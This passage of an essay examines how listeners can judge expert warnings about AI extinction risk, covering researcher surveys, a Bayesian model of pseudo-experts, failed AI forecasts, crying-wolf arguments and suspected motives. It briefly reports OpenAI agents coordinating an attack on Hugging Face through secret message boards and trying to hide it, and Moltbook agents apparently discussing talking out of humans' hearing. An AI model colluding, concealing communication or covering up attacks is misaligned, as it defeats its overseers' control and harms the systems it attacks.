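Grace and her colleagues surveyed far more people, 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median estimate for the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power was 5%. Kestin and Soares report a mean of 16.2%, raised by a minority who gave very large figures. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones.

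Grace's team invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI. He declined because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried researchers are. The unsigned article's figure of 3% apparently comes from a University College London survey in which researchers described AI's risks in their own words. Asking the question this way avoids Dietterich's objection, but a researcher who doesn't mention extinction may still worry about it.

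Researchers' forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that their median date moved by more than 69 years when the question changed from a machine that could do most human professions to the full automation of labour. The milestones differ, but so large a gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view of when either would arrive. Researchers may know more than anyone else about how AI works and still not be experts, in Goldman's sense, on its future.

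In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the risks if things continued as usual, and for five even with practical precautions. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A single bad hurricane can cause financial losses that large, so the ratings don't show how likely these experts think extinction is.

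### How pseudo-experts dilute a careful warning

Suppose again that a listener starts by giving a claim about AI a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99. Careful analysts would assert the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 1% of the time if it were false. She hears one of them assert it:

new odds = 1/99 × 0.90/0.01 = 90/99, or a chance of about 48%

Now suppose that half the people who speak on the subject are pseudo-experts. They would also assert the claim 90% of the time if it were true, but 50% of the time if it were false, perhaps because it gets them attention either way. The listener can't tell the two groups apart. If the claim is false, the chance that a randomly chosen speaker asserts it is halfway between 1% and 50%, or 25.5%:

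new odds = 1/99 × 0.90/0.255 ≈ 3.5/99, or a chance of about 3%

The careful analyst may have used the same words in both cases. She has lost nearly all her influence because of what other people say, though the listener has made no mistake.

It doesn't take many pseudo-experts to do most of the damage:

| Share of speakers who are pseudo-experts | Listener's belief after hearing one speaker assert the claim |
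|---|---|
| 0% | 48% |
| 1% | 38% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 2% |

A group's influence on public perception depends on its share of the voices people hear, not its share of the people who study AI risk. If pseudo-experts appear on television more often than experts do, a few of them can account for most of what the public hears.

The size of the effect depends on the convenient assumptions that the listener knows how often each group makes false claims, reasons perfectly from those numbers, hears only one speaker and learns nothing from the speaker's argument. It also depends on the careful analysts being extremely reliable. If they were less reliable, they would have less influence to lose. For example, if they asserted the claim 10% of the time when it was false, hearing one of them would raise the listener's belief to only 8%, and mixing in pseudo-experts would reduce that to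 3%.

Hearing more speakers helps if they reach their conclusions separately. Four speakers from the half-and-half group who asserted the claim independently would raise the listener's belief to about 61%, higher than a single careful analyst could raise it. If three of them were repeating the first, her belief would stay at 3%.

The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. If we reverse the numbers in the first example, a listener who is 99% sure of a danger would become 52% sure after hearing a careful sceptic deny it. If half of all sceptics were pseudo-experts who would often deny the danger even if it were real, she would stay about 97% sure. So careful sceptics also have a reason to want ignorant sceptics to keep quiet.

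No study appears to have measured this effect for AI. Kestin and Soares, for example, did not vary who else their audience had heard. Real listeners may also behave differently from the one in the calculation. They might forget who made a claim and remember only that they have heard it many times, in which case pseudo-experts would make it more believable.

### The warnings of September 2026

Who counts as an expert became headline news in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and explained why on X. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the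 people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, which means making it want what people want. In a follow-up, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about AI systems improving themselves. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told viewers current models posed no risk of extinction because they weren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that extent.

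Hinton supported Hubinger on the BBC programme *Newsnight* on 9 September. He called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" of the risk and thought it would be very foolish to assume it was as low as 1%, but warned that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. When the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, checked that he meant killing all humans, he said yes, and she replied, "Wow... oh my God." The American senator Bernie Sanders told the same programme that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts were saying this.

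Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* lists nine researchers, including Coxon, who voiced such fears within three days. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, who wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), collects some estimates of the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulated AI or coordinated a slowdown. These figures cover different periods and conditions, which may explain some of the spread. But disagreement this wide is still a reason to suspect that none of these researchers understands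 the risk very well.

Coxon was a good witness to what his colleagues believed. Goldman points out that a juror can assess an eyewitness without having seen the crime, by checking whether the witness was there and could see. Coxon had worked at both companies, and people who still worked there confirmed his account. The same kind of check can't establish whether AI could kill everyone by 2030, because no one has seen that happen.

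### Whether building AI makes someone an expert on extinction

Some critics questioned the speakers' honesty by calling the warnings marketing. Others accepted that the speakers were sincere but doubted their expertise. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to Prospect, she objects that journalists uncritically believe people from the industry, whether they promise wonders or warn of doom, and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

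Ball went further and argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. He thought Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith. But when CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, Coxon pointed to an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ball said he could have made up that story without any inside knowledge. He also complained that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number.

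The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether it is possible, and that making today's language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He described self-improving AI as an idea that futurists had been peddling since the 1960s, when Good published his paper. Newport also argued that the companies' belief in superintelligence still does harm, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race take less care.

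One of Newport's readers replied that the best models had scored under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in early 2026 and had completely solved it by September. This is partly right. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with memory-management features that OpenAI designed, but 62.7% in the set-up that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses to compare models. Such rapid progress makes it harder to be confident that superintelligence is many innovations away, but it doesn't show whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

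Ball is right that Hubinger's number has no visible method behind it, but the same is true of any other number, including a very low one. Hinton acknowledged this on *Newsnight*. If nobody can calculate the risk, that is a reason to distrust precise estimates, but it doesn't support certainty that the risk is negligible.

Insiders can also see things that outsiders can't observe directly. Hubinger, for example, said that AI was speeding up its own development faster than Anthropic had expected. This access makes his opinion worth more on how soon powerful systems might arrive, but it doesn't help much with whether they could kill eight billion people. Marks's remark about senior staff needs similar care. They may worry more because they know more, or because the company's founders had strong beliefs about superintelligence and hired people who shared them.

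Another reply to the critics cites that summer's accidents. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes how some 1,200 of OpenAI's agents planned the attack on Hugging Face on secret message boards and tried to cover it up. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, responds that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. Both accounts can be true. The attack is good evidence that a leading company can fail to control its own agents. But people stopped it, and it doesn't show that they couldn't stop a more capable system.

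The critics' argument also applies to the critics. If building AI doesn't make someone an expert on human extinction, neither does studying language, writing about science or teaching computer science. Bender allows for this in her conclusion, where she asks for "many different kinds of expertise". For example, a presenter could invite a virologist to respond when Hinton says AI could design a deadly virus. The Reuters Institute (2026), in a paper on how journalists choose experts, similarly argues that democracy needs "adversarial exchanges, not quiet consensus".

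### The cost of asking for credentials

Listeners who can't tell careful analysts from pseudo-experts could listen only to people with the right credentials. In the earlier example, half the speakers are pseudo-experts. A test that sorted speakers correctly nine times out of ten would reduce that share to a tenth among those who passed, which would raise the listener's belief from 3% to 13%.

But a new subject has no credentials. Yudkowsky did not go to university, and when he began writing about superintelligence, no university taught AI safety. Yampolskiy shows how hard it is to apply a credential test consistently. He lists as "biased" the objection that AI safety researchers don't write code, yet he wants people to give much less weight to public intellectuals who have no formal training in AI safety, including web developers, psychologists and "professional atheists". In 2000, that rule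 would have discounted everyone writing about the danger, because nobody could have had the training.

Most people with credentials were unconvinced at the time, including the AAAI panel of 2009. A listener who trusted only credentials would have dismissed the subject until researchers changed their minds. We don't yet know whether the early warnings about extinction were right. But researchers at universities and AI companies now work on problems that people without credentials helped to raise, and requiring credentials would have kept those people out of the discussion.

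In a young field, a credential test might pass only 20% of careful analysts and the 10% of pseudo-experts who have impressive titles. A third of those who passed would then be pseudo-experts. Hearing from someone who passed would raise the listener's belief to about 5%, compared with 3% without the test, but she would never hear from four out of five careful analysts.

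## What failed predictions and false alarms do to later warnings

Listeners who can't judge a speaker's credentials can still check whether earlier predictions about AI came true. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrongly predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The people who warn of extinction today didn't make that forecast, but they too ask the public to believe a claim about what machines will soon do.

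A false alarm is a warning of an event that then does not happen. Most mistaken predictions about AI, including Simon's forecast, were failed promises instead. A failed promise is evidence only about when powerful AI will arrive, but people who no longer believe it will arrive are unlikely to worry about its goals.

### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) is the best-known study of past AI predictions. It uses 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute collected from publications since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the stated year if the forecaster gave it a 50% chance.

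The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in about two decades. Experts put it 16 to 25 years away in 21 of their 62 predictions (34%), and non-experts did so in 13 of their 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A date twenty years away suits forecasters because it makes their work seem important, and they will probably retire before it can be proved wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

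Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else at predicting AI, and other writers repeated this. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, however, the result came from a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. They had picked out experts using a column that recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the possible answers. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Five people, including Good and Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison.

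Armstrong then repeated the count, grouping people by what they worked on. One group was researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

| Group | Predicted human-level AI in 10–25 years | Predicted it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
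| Others | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict a date 10 to 25 years away, though Armstrong warned that the data are very sparse. The AGI researchers may have known more about the problem, or they may have chosen to work on it because they already thought they could solve it soon.

The dataset also overstates how wrong researchers as a whole have been. AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries from its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which left 65 predictions. The six from before 1980 all expected AI sooner than the median of thirty years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But a 1970s survey reached about ten times as many people as those six predictions represent, and most of the computer scientists who answered thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. In later surveys, too, people tend to give dates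 about a decade later than similar people give in public. People with an exciting date are more likely to announce it, so the public hears and later remembers the forecasters who were most likely to be wrong.

### Kurzweil's grades and Musk's moving date

Kurzweil's predictions are easier to check than most forecasters' because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of them for 2009 and 2019. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, recruited nine volunteers to grade 172 of the predictions for 2009. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers was harsher, judging 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Kurzweil had graded himself and counted 102 correct out of 108.

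Ray Kurzweil's predictions did worse over twenty years. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 34 volunteers graded 105 of his predictions for that year and rated 12% true, 12% weakly true and 52% false. The programmer Luu checked a list that Kurzweil's admirers cite as evidence of 86% accuracy, and put the figure at 7%.

Much of this gap comes from how people score predictions. Kurzweil predicted that long-distance travel would use intelligent roads while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, so a mistaken forecast scored 50%. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also found his predictions hard to score.

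Luu argues that the predictions failed because Kurzweil rounds the evidence up to fit his curves. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a year every year. At that rate, a person's remaining life would never run out. Luu puts the actual annual gain at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

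Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate on some subjects than on others, though. The five predictions for 2019 that every volunteer marked false were all about virtual reality, such as phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images. The volunteers gave much better marks to his prediction that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. He also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation, and few people would now call that absurd. Anyone judging his dates for AI should give more weight to his record on software than to his record on virtual reality, and should disregard his own grading of his predictions.

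Elon Musk makes shorter-term forecasts. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) describes how his AGI forecast moved from 2025 to 2026, and NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026) quotes his remarks to the World Economic Forum a few weeks later. His two latest dates appear in Marcus (2026), *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, and Jin (2026), *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* [AI will surpass humans in all fields by the end of 2027].

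| When Musk said it | What he expected | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | Morris |
| May 2024 | AGI | 2025 | Gizmodo |
| Late 2025 | AGI at his own company, xAI | Perhaps 2026 | Gizmodo |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | NDTV |
| August 2026 | AI better than people at anything digital | End of 2027 | Marcus |
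| September 2026 | AI better than people in all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Jin |

The claims differ, and he hedged several of them with "might" or "my guess". But he moved his date back two years between April 2024 and September 2026, a span of about two and a half years, so the forecast event stayed between one and two years away. Electrek (2026), a website about electric vehicles, says his AI forecasts have been wrong every time, which is true of those whose dates have passed.

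Marcus twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars, and says Musk never replied. He mainly complains that journalists report each new date without mentioning the old ones. If he is right, many people who hear Musk's forecasts don't know that the earlier ones failed, so those failures can't make them more careful. Musk also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so people who do know his record may trust its warning less, even though many others signed it.

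### GPT-2, AI 2027 and Moltbook

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs, but published only a small version of it. OpenAI's later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explains that a staged release would leave time to study risks and benefits as the models got larger. VentureBeat reports that the company was worried about misuse, including automated deepfakes. Fake news was another common fear.

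According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI then released a medium version in May, a large one in August and the full model in November, while several outside researchers copied the work in whole or in part. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. OpenAI said in August that malicious use of the large version might still change its plans, and in November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its other findings included that people found the text convincing and that the text was hard to detect (Synced, 2019).

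People later remembered GPT-2 as the model that was "too dangerous to release", and it became a stock example of a false alarm about AI. OpenAI had warned that people might misuse the model, not that it would cause a disaster or extinction, and it delayed the full version for nine months. Critics can fairly say that the delay achieved little, since others could copy the model. But the absence of misuse before the full release in November doesn't show that the worry was foolish, because most people had no access to the full model until then.

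*AI 2027* made a much bolder claim. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, published this scenario in April 2025 with Scott Alexander and three others. In it, AI takes over programming in 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. The scenario has two endings, and in one of them AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. The five writers did not all think 2027 was the most likely date. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected later dates.

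At the end of 2025 they published a new model that put full automation of programming about three years later than their earlier one had, and newspapers reported that a leading forecaster had pushed back the predicted date of humanity's destruction. In early 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025. Progress on what they could measure had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, though most of their other predictions were roughly on course. At that pace, the events the scenario describes for the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. A few months later, they moved their dates somewhat earlier again.

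Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave themselves a much lower mark than Kurzweil gave himself. But they chose to put a year in the title of "AI 2027", so they will have little reason to complain if the year ends quietly and far more people remember the title than their median forecast.

Moltbook was a different kind of false alarm, because it concerned something people thought was already happening. It was a social network for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and it opened in late January 2026. Within days its agents seemed to be founding a religion and discussing how to talk without humans listening. Musk called it the very early stages of the Singularity. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, said it was the most incredible thing close to a science-fiction takeoff that he had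 seen recently.

Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that anyone could access the site's database. It listed about 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner, and people could post as agents. Some of the most alarming posts seem to have come from people, or from agents that people had told what to write. MIT Technology Review called the episode "peak AI theater".

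Less than six months later, some of OpenAI's agents did plan the attack on Hugging Face together. Anyone who had concluded from Moltbook that all reports of agents plotting together were staged would have wrongly dismissed a report that mattered. The better lesson from Moltbook was to ask who had written the posts, and in July outside investigators did examine the agents' messages.

### The charge of crying wolf

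In Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. At a conference in December 2024, New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose applied the fable to AI safety advocates. He said people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

Jones (2026) wrote *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* on behalf of Pull the Plug, a British campaign that wants AI regulated. He thinks AI could help to build biological weapons or attack power grids, and he fears that constant exaggeration will stop people from taking those dangers seriously. But he offers no evidence about what the public believes. Two of the failures he lists, Bill Gates's promise in 2004 to end spam within two years and Musk's forecast of a man on Mars, were promises by people selling technology rather than warnings.

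The doctor Prasad reasons similarly about the extinction estimates of September 2026. He accepts that the people who gave them were sincere, but he remembers sincere colleagues who promised that doctors would use genetics to choose patients' blood-pressure pills by 2015, and that a cure for all cancer was coming. He also wonders whether AI is another Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. His medical examples show that confident experts often misjudge their own fields. Y2K is a poor example, because programmers spent years repairing the fault before the date arrived. A predicted disaster may fail to happen because people acted on the warning.

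Others say that people have always expected new technology to end the world. An investor at the conference where Roose spoke gave trains and electricity as examples, but there doesn't seem to have been a serious argument that either would wipe out humanity. Victorian doctors worried, mistakenly, that the motion of trains would drive passengers mad. New Yorkers had a reasonable fear of electric wires, and demanded that companies bury them after a series of deaths in the 1880s.

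A more specific charge is that AI safety advocates have predicted catastrophes that did not occur. A sympathiser on the Effective Altruism Forum looked into this and asked on Twitter for examples, but nobody produced a specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false. The request mostly reached people who already shared the sympathiser's fears, and someone with no sympathy for the movement might have found examples. The best-known warnings of 2023 contained no dates. Hinton expected AI to surpass people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say he was wrong before 2043.

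Some warnings have been overstated. In 2023 one policy group proposed strict controls for models trained with at least 10²³ calculations, which it thought might pose an existential risk. Companies had already released models above that limit without causing human extinction. The group was proposing caution, not predicting disaster, but most people won't notice the difference. They will remember that someone mentioned extinction in connection with a chatbot.

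In YouGov's polls, public concern fell between 2023 and the end of 2024, then rose again in 2025 while the warnings continued. The fall fits the claim that repeated warnings steadily wear out the public, but if that were so, concern should have kept falling.

### What false alarms do in other fields

Most tornado warnings are false alarms, so they are a good place to look for a crying-wolf effect. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared U.S. tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 by the local false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a similar tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, depending on how they measured the ratio.

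They counted casualties and did not observe who took shelter, so something else that was correlated with false alarms could have caused the extra deaths. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) asked people directly, in four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern states. The false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person would take shelter, and most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. However, people who say in a survey that they would take shelter may not do so when a warning comes.

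In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), participants decided night after night whether to treat a town's roads against ice. They saw a temperature forecast and advice on what to do, and paid a heavy penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. People who had received more false alarms followed the advice less often, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling participants how likely a freeze was helped more, leading them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

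These studies suggest that false alarms can make people less responsive to later warnings, but that the effect is moderate and hard to find in some settings. None of them found that people ignore warnings altogether.

It is unclear how much of this applies to warnings of AI extinction. People who get many false tornado warnings also see real tornadoes, or hear about one in the next county, so they know that some warnings are right. Nobody has ever seen a correct warning of human extinction, so each false alarm could do more damage. On the other hand, a false tornado warning is usually exposed within the hour, while most warnings about AI have no deadline and never visibly fail. Responding to a tornado warning also takes only half an hour in the basement. Slowing down AI could require large sacrifices for years, and people may want a better track record from anyone who asks for that.

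The result about probabilities seems the most likely to carry over to AI warnings, but the participants treating roads saw the outcome of every forecast and could learn what "30%" meant in practice. Someone who hears that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has no series of past outcomes to learn from.

### How much a quiet year should count

Suppose one forecaster says that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years, and another says there is no risk at all. Three years pass and nothing happens. If the first forecaster's risk is spread evenly, about 3% of it belonged to those three years, so she expected them to be quiet with a probability of 97%. The second forecaster was certain of it. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, the number by which a listener should multiply her odds:

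"10% within ten years", after three quiet years: 0.97 ÷ 1 = 0.97

"80% by the end of this year", after a quiet year: 0.20 ÷ 1 = 0.20

If the listener started out thinking the two forecasters were equally likely to be right, three quiet years lower her trust in the first one from 50% to about 49%. If that forecaster had instead said "80% by the end of this year", a single quiet year would lower her trust to about 17%, and a second such miss would lower it to about 4%.

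A critic who says in 2029 that the 10% estimates of September 2026 have been refuted will be mistaken. If Musk's "probably" in April 2024 meant 80%, a listener comparing him with someone who thought the event he predicted was impossible should have divided her odds that Musk was right by five when it hadn't happened by the end of 2025.

A forecast of 10% is safe partly because it is such a weak claim. Armstrong and Sotala point out more generally that adding caveats to a prediction makes it more likely to be true but less informative about the future. After ten years without the event, the forecaster can say she gave that outcome a 90% probability and repeat her warning for the next ten years. If she does this for thirty years and nothing happens, the likelihood ratio is still 0.9³, or about 0.73. A listener who began 50% confident in her forecasts would then be about 42% confident.

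If a forecaster warns of a small chance of catastrophe each year, the years without one never count in her favour, because a forecaster who saw no risk predicted them slightly better. Only a catastrophe would strongly support her warning. Her case has to rest on her reasons, or on forecasts of nearer and less severe events that other people can score.

Some warnings are even harder to test. Coxon's statement that his colleagues believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" gives a deadline but no probability. If the decade ends without such a catastrophe, his supporters will point out that he said only "could", but other people will remember the deadline.

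### When the doubters were wrong

For most of AI's history, skeptics had a better record than optimists. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI researchers' optimism in the 1960s, and he was right that they were nowhere near their goal. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his criticism among its five cases, along with the overconfident plans for the field's founding conference in 1956.

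Later doubters did less well when they named something that machines could not do:

- In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program would beat every human at chess unless it had general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.
- That year the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. It took 19.
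- In January 2022 LeCun said that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, however powerful the model was. Within about a year, chatbots were answering that question correctly.

These predictions by doubters are famous because they were wrong, so they can't show how often doubters are wrong. Forecasting contests are a fairer test because everyone answers the same questions in advance. In 2021, professional forecasters expected the best AI system to solve about 13% of a set of difficult school mathematics problems by the following June, but it solved 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier contests) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and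 Google DeepMind both reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

By the same calculation used for the warnings, this was a worse miss than a failed 80% forecast. The superforecasters gave the medal a 2.3% chance, so their likelihood ratio against someone who gave it 50% is 0.023 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.05. A fair record of AI forecasts should include this one as well as Musk's for 2025.

Doubters can also shift their position without saying so, by naming a harder test of real intelligence each time a machine passes one, much as Musk names a later year. Marcus has at least written his tests down. At the end of 2024, in a wager about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027, he set ten challenges, some easy for ordinary people and some possible only for exceptional ones. In September 2026 he counted approximately none as solved. The count is his own, but other people can check it, and he could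 still be proved wrong before the wager ends.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, compared with 3% among the specialists. Their failure to foresee the gold medal is a reason to distrust their sense of how fast AI is improving, but a weaker reason to distrust their view of what a more capable machine would do. The institute found no clear link between the forecasters' accuracy on questions that had already been settled and how much they worried about extinction.

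## The suspicion that warnings and denials serve someone's interest

A forecaster's record shows how often she has been right, but not whether she believes what she says. Listeners have reason to wonder whether warnings about AI are sincere, because the companies whose leaders talk about human extinction also sell AI. About a quarter of Americans think the talk is marketing. People who dismiss the danger can also have money at stake. Critics of the warnings make several different accusations, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

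### Selling AI, shutting out competitors and keeping power

The most common accusation is that warnings advertise the product. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that companies hoping for trillion-dollar share sales must seem to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could kill everyone. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the danger may be real, but thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not the speakers intend them to. If he is right, the speakers may be sincere, and examining their motives won't settle whether warnings sell AI. That would require comparing what investors and customers do after hearing a warning with what they do without one.

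The columnist Parmy Olson suspects more deliberate salesmanship. In The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, she cites research since the 1940s which found that speakers are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially to educated or sceptical people. In the best-known early experiment, American soldiers heard talks arguing that the war with Japan would be long. Soldiers who had expected a short war were more likely to change their minds if the talk included arguments for the other side. This research applies only loosely to AI companies, because a company that calls its product frighteningly capable is partly boasting, not just admitting a weakness.

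Fear can also be bad for business, because a message that excites investors may frighten the voters who decide whether a data centre is built in their town. Fortune reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's policy chief thought AI companies needed to do "a much better job" of talking about AI, at a time when industry leaders were facing personal attacks.

Another accusation is that AI companies want regulation because it would shut out their competitors. Economists use the term regulatory capture for rules or regulators that come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen compared the AI debate to an old story about alcohol laws, in which Baptist preachers wanted a ban on Sunday sales for moral reasons and bootleggers wanted it because it would increase their own sales. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies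 as the bootleggers. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Both men had made their money investing in technology companies, which gave them their own reasons to dislike regulation.

The accusation that AI companies call for regulation to shut out competitors has some basis. When Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023, he proposed that the government license the most capable AI models, and a large company can afford the paperwork for a licence more easily than a start-up can. But OpenAI opposed a bill requiring safety precautions that California's legislature passed in 2024. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared nearly all small competitors. Anthropic supported a Californian law in 2025, but that law also puts its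 heaviest duties on the largest developers. Strict rules could still hurt start-ups that build on other companies' freely available models, if the rules made those companies stop releasing them.

The broadest accusation is that warnings keep power with the people who build AI. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work", and complains that governments in the United States, Britain and Europe have focused on speculative future systems. If only a few companies understand the danger, governments will turn to those companies for advice. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of a model called Mythos, gives critics an example. It warns that the spread of AI hacking skills could have severe consequences for economies and national security, and concludes that the United States and its allies must keep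 "a decisive lead in AI technology", which benefits Anthropic as an American AI company.

A speaker's demands are therefore a useful clue to whether a warning serves her interest. If she says that AI could kill everyone, so her company should build it first, her demand suits her company. A demand that nobody build it does not, and the people who campaign hardest about extinction mostly want the companies to stop.

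### Criti-hype, and Bender and Hanna's argument

Critics can advertise a technology without meaning to. In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and repeats companies' exaggerated claims about how much a technology will change the world, but predicts harm instead of benefit. One of his examples was *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary that in his view exaggerated social media companies' power to control people's behaviour. He noted that academics do this too, and receive grants to study the ethics of technologies that may never work. He also borrowed another historian's phrase, "wishful worries", for problems it would be nice to have.

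A reader can identify criti-hype by asking where a critic got her idea of what the technology can do. If she took it from a press release, her criticism is only as reliable as the press release. This applies to anyone who argues that extinction is near because a company says its next model will be astonishing. It applies much less to Good, who wrote in 1965, when nobody was selling the kind of machine he described, or to Carlsmith, whose argument is about what would happen if people built certain systems.

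Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar objection, but go further. Their article, Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, argues roughly as follows:

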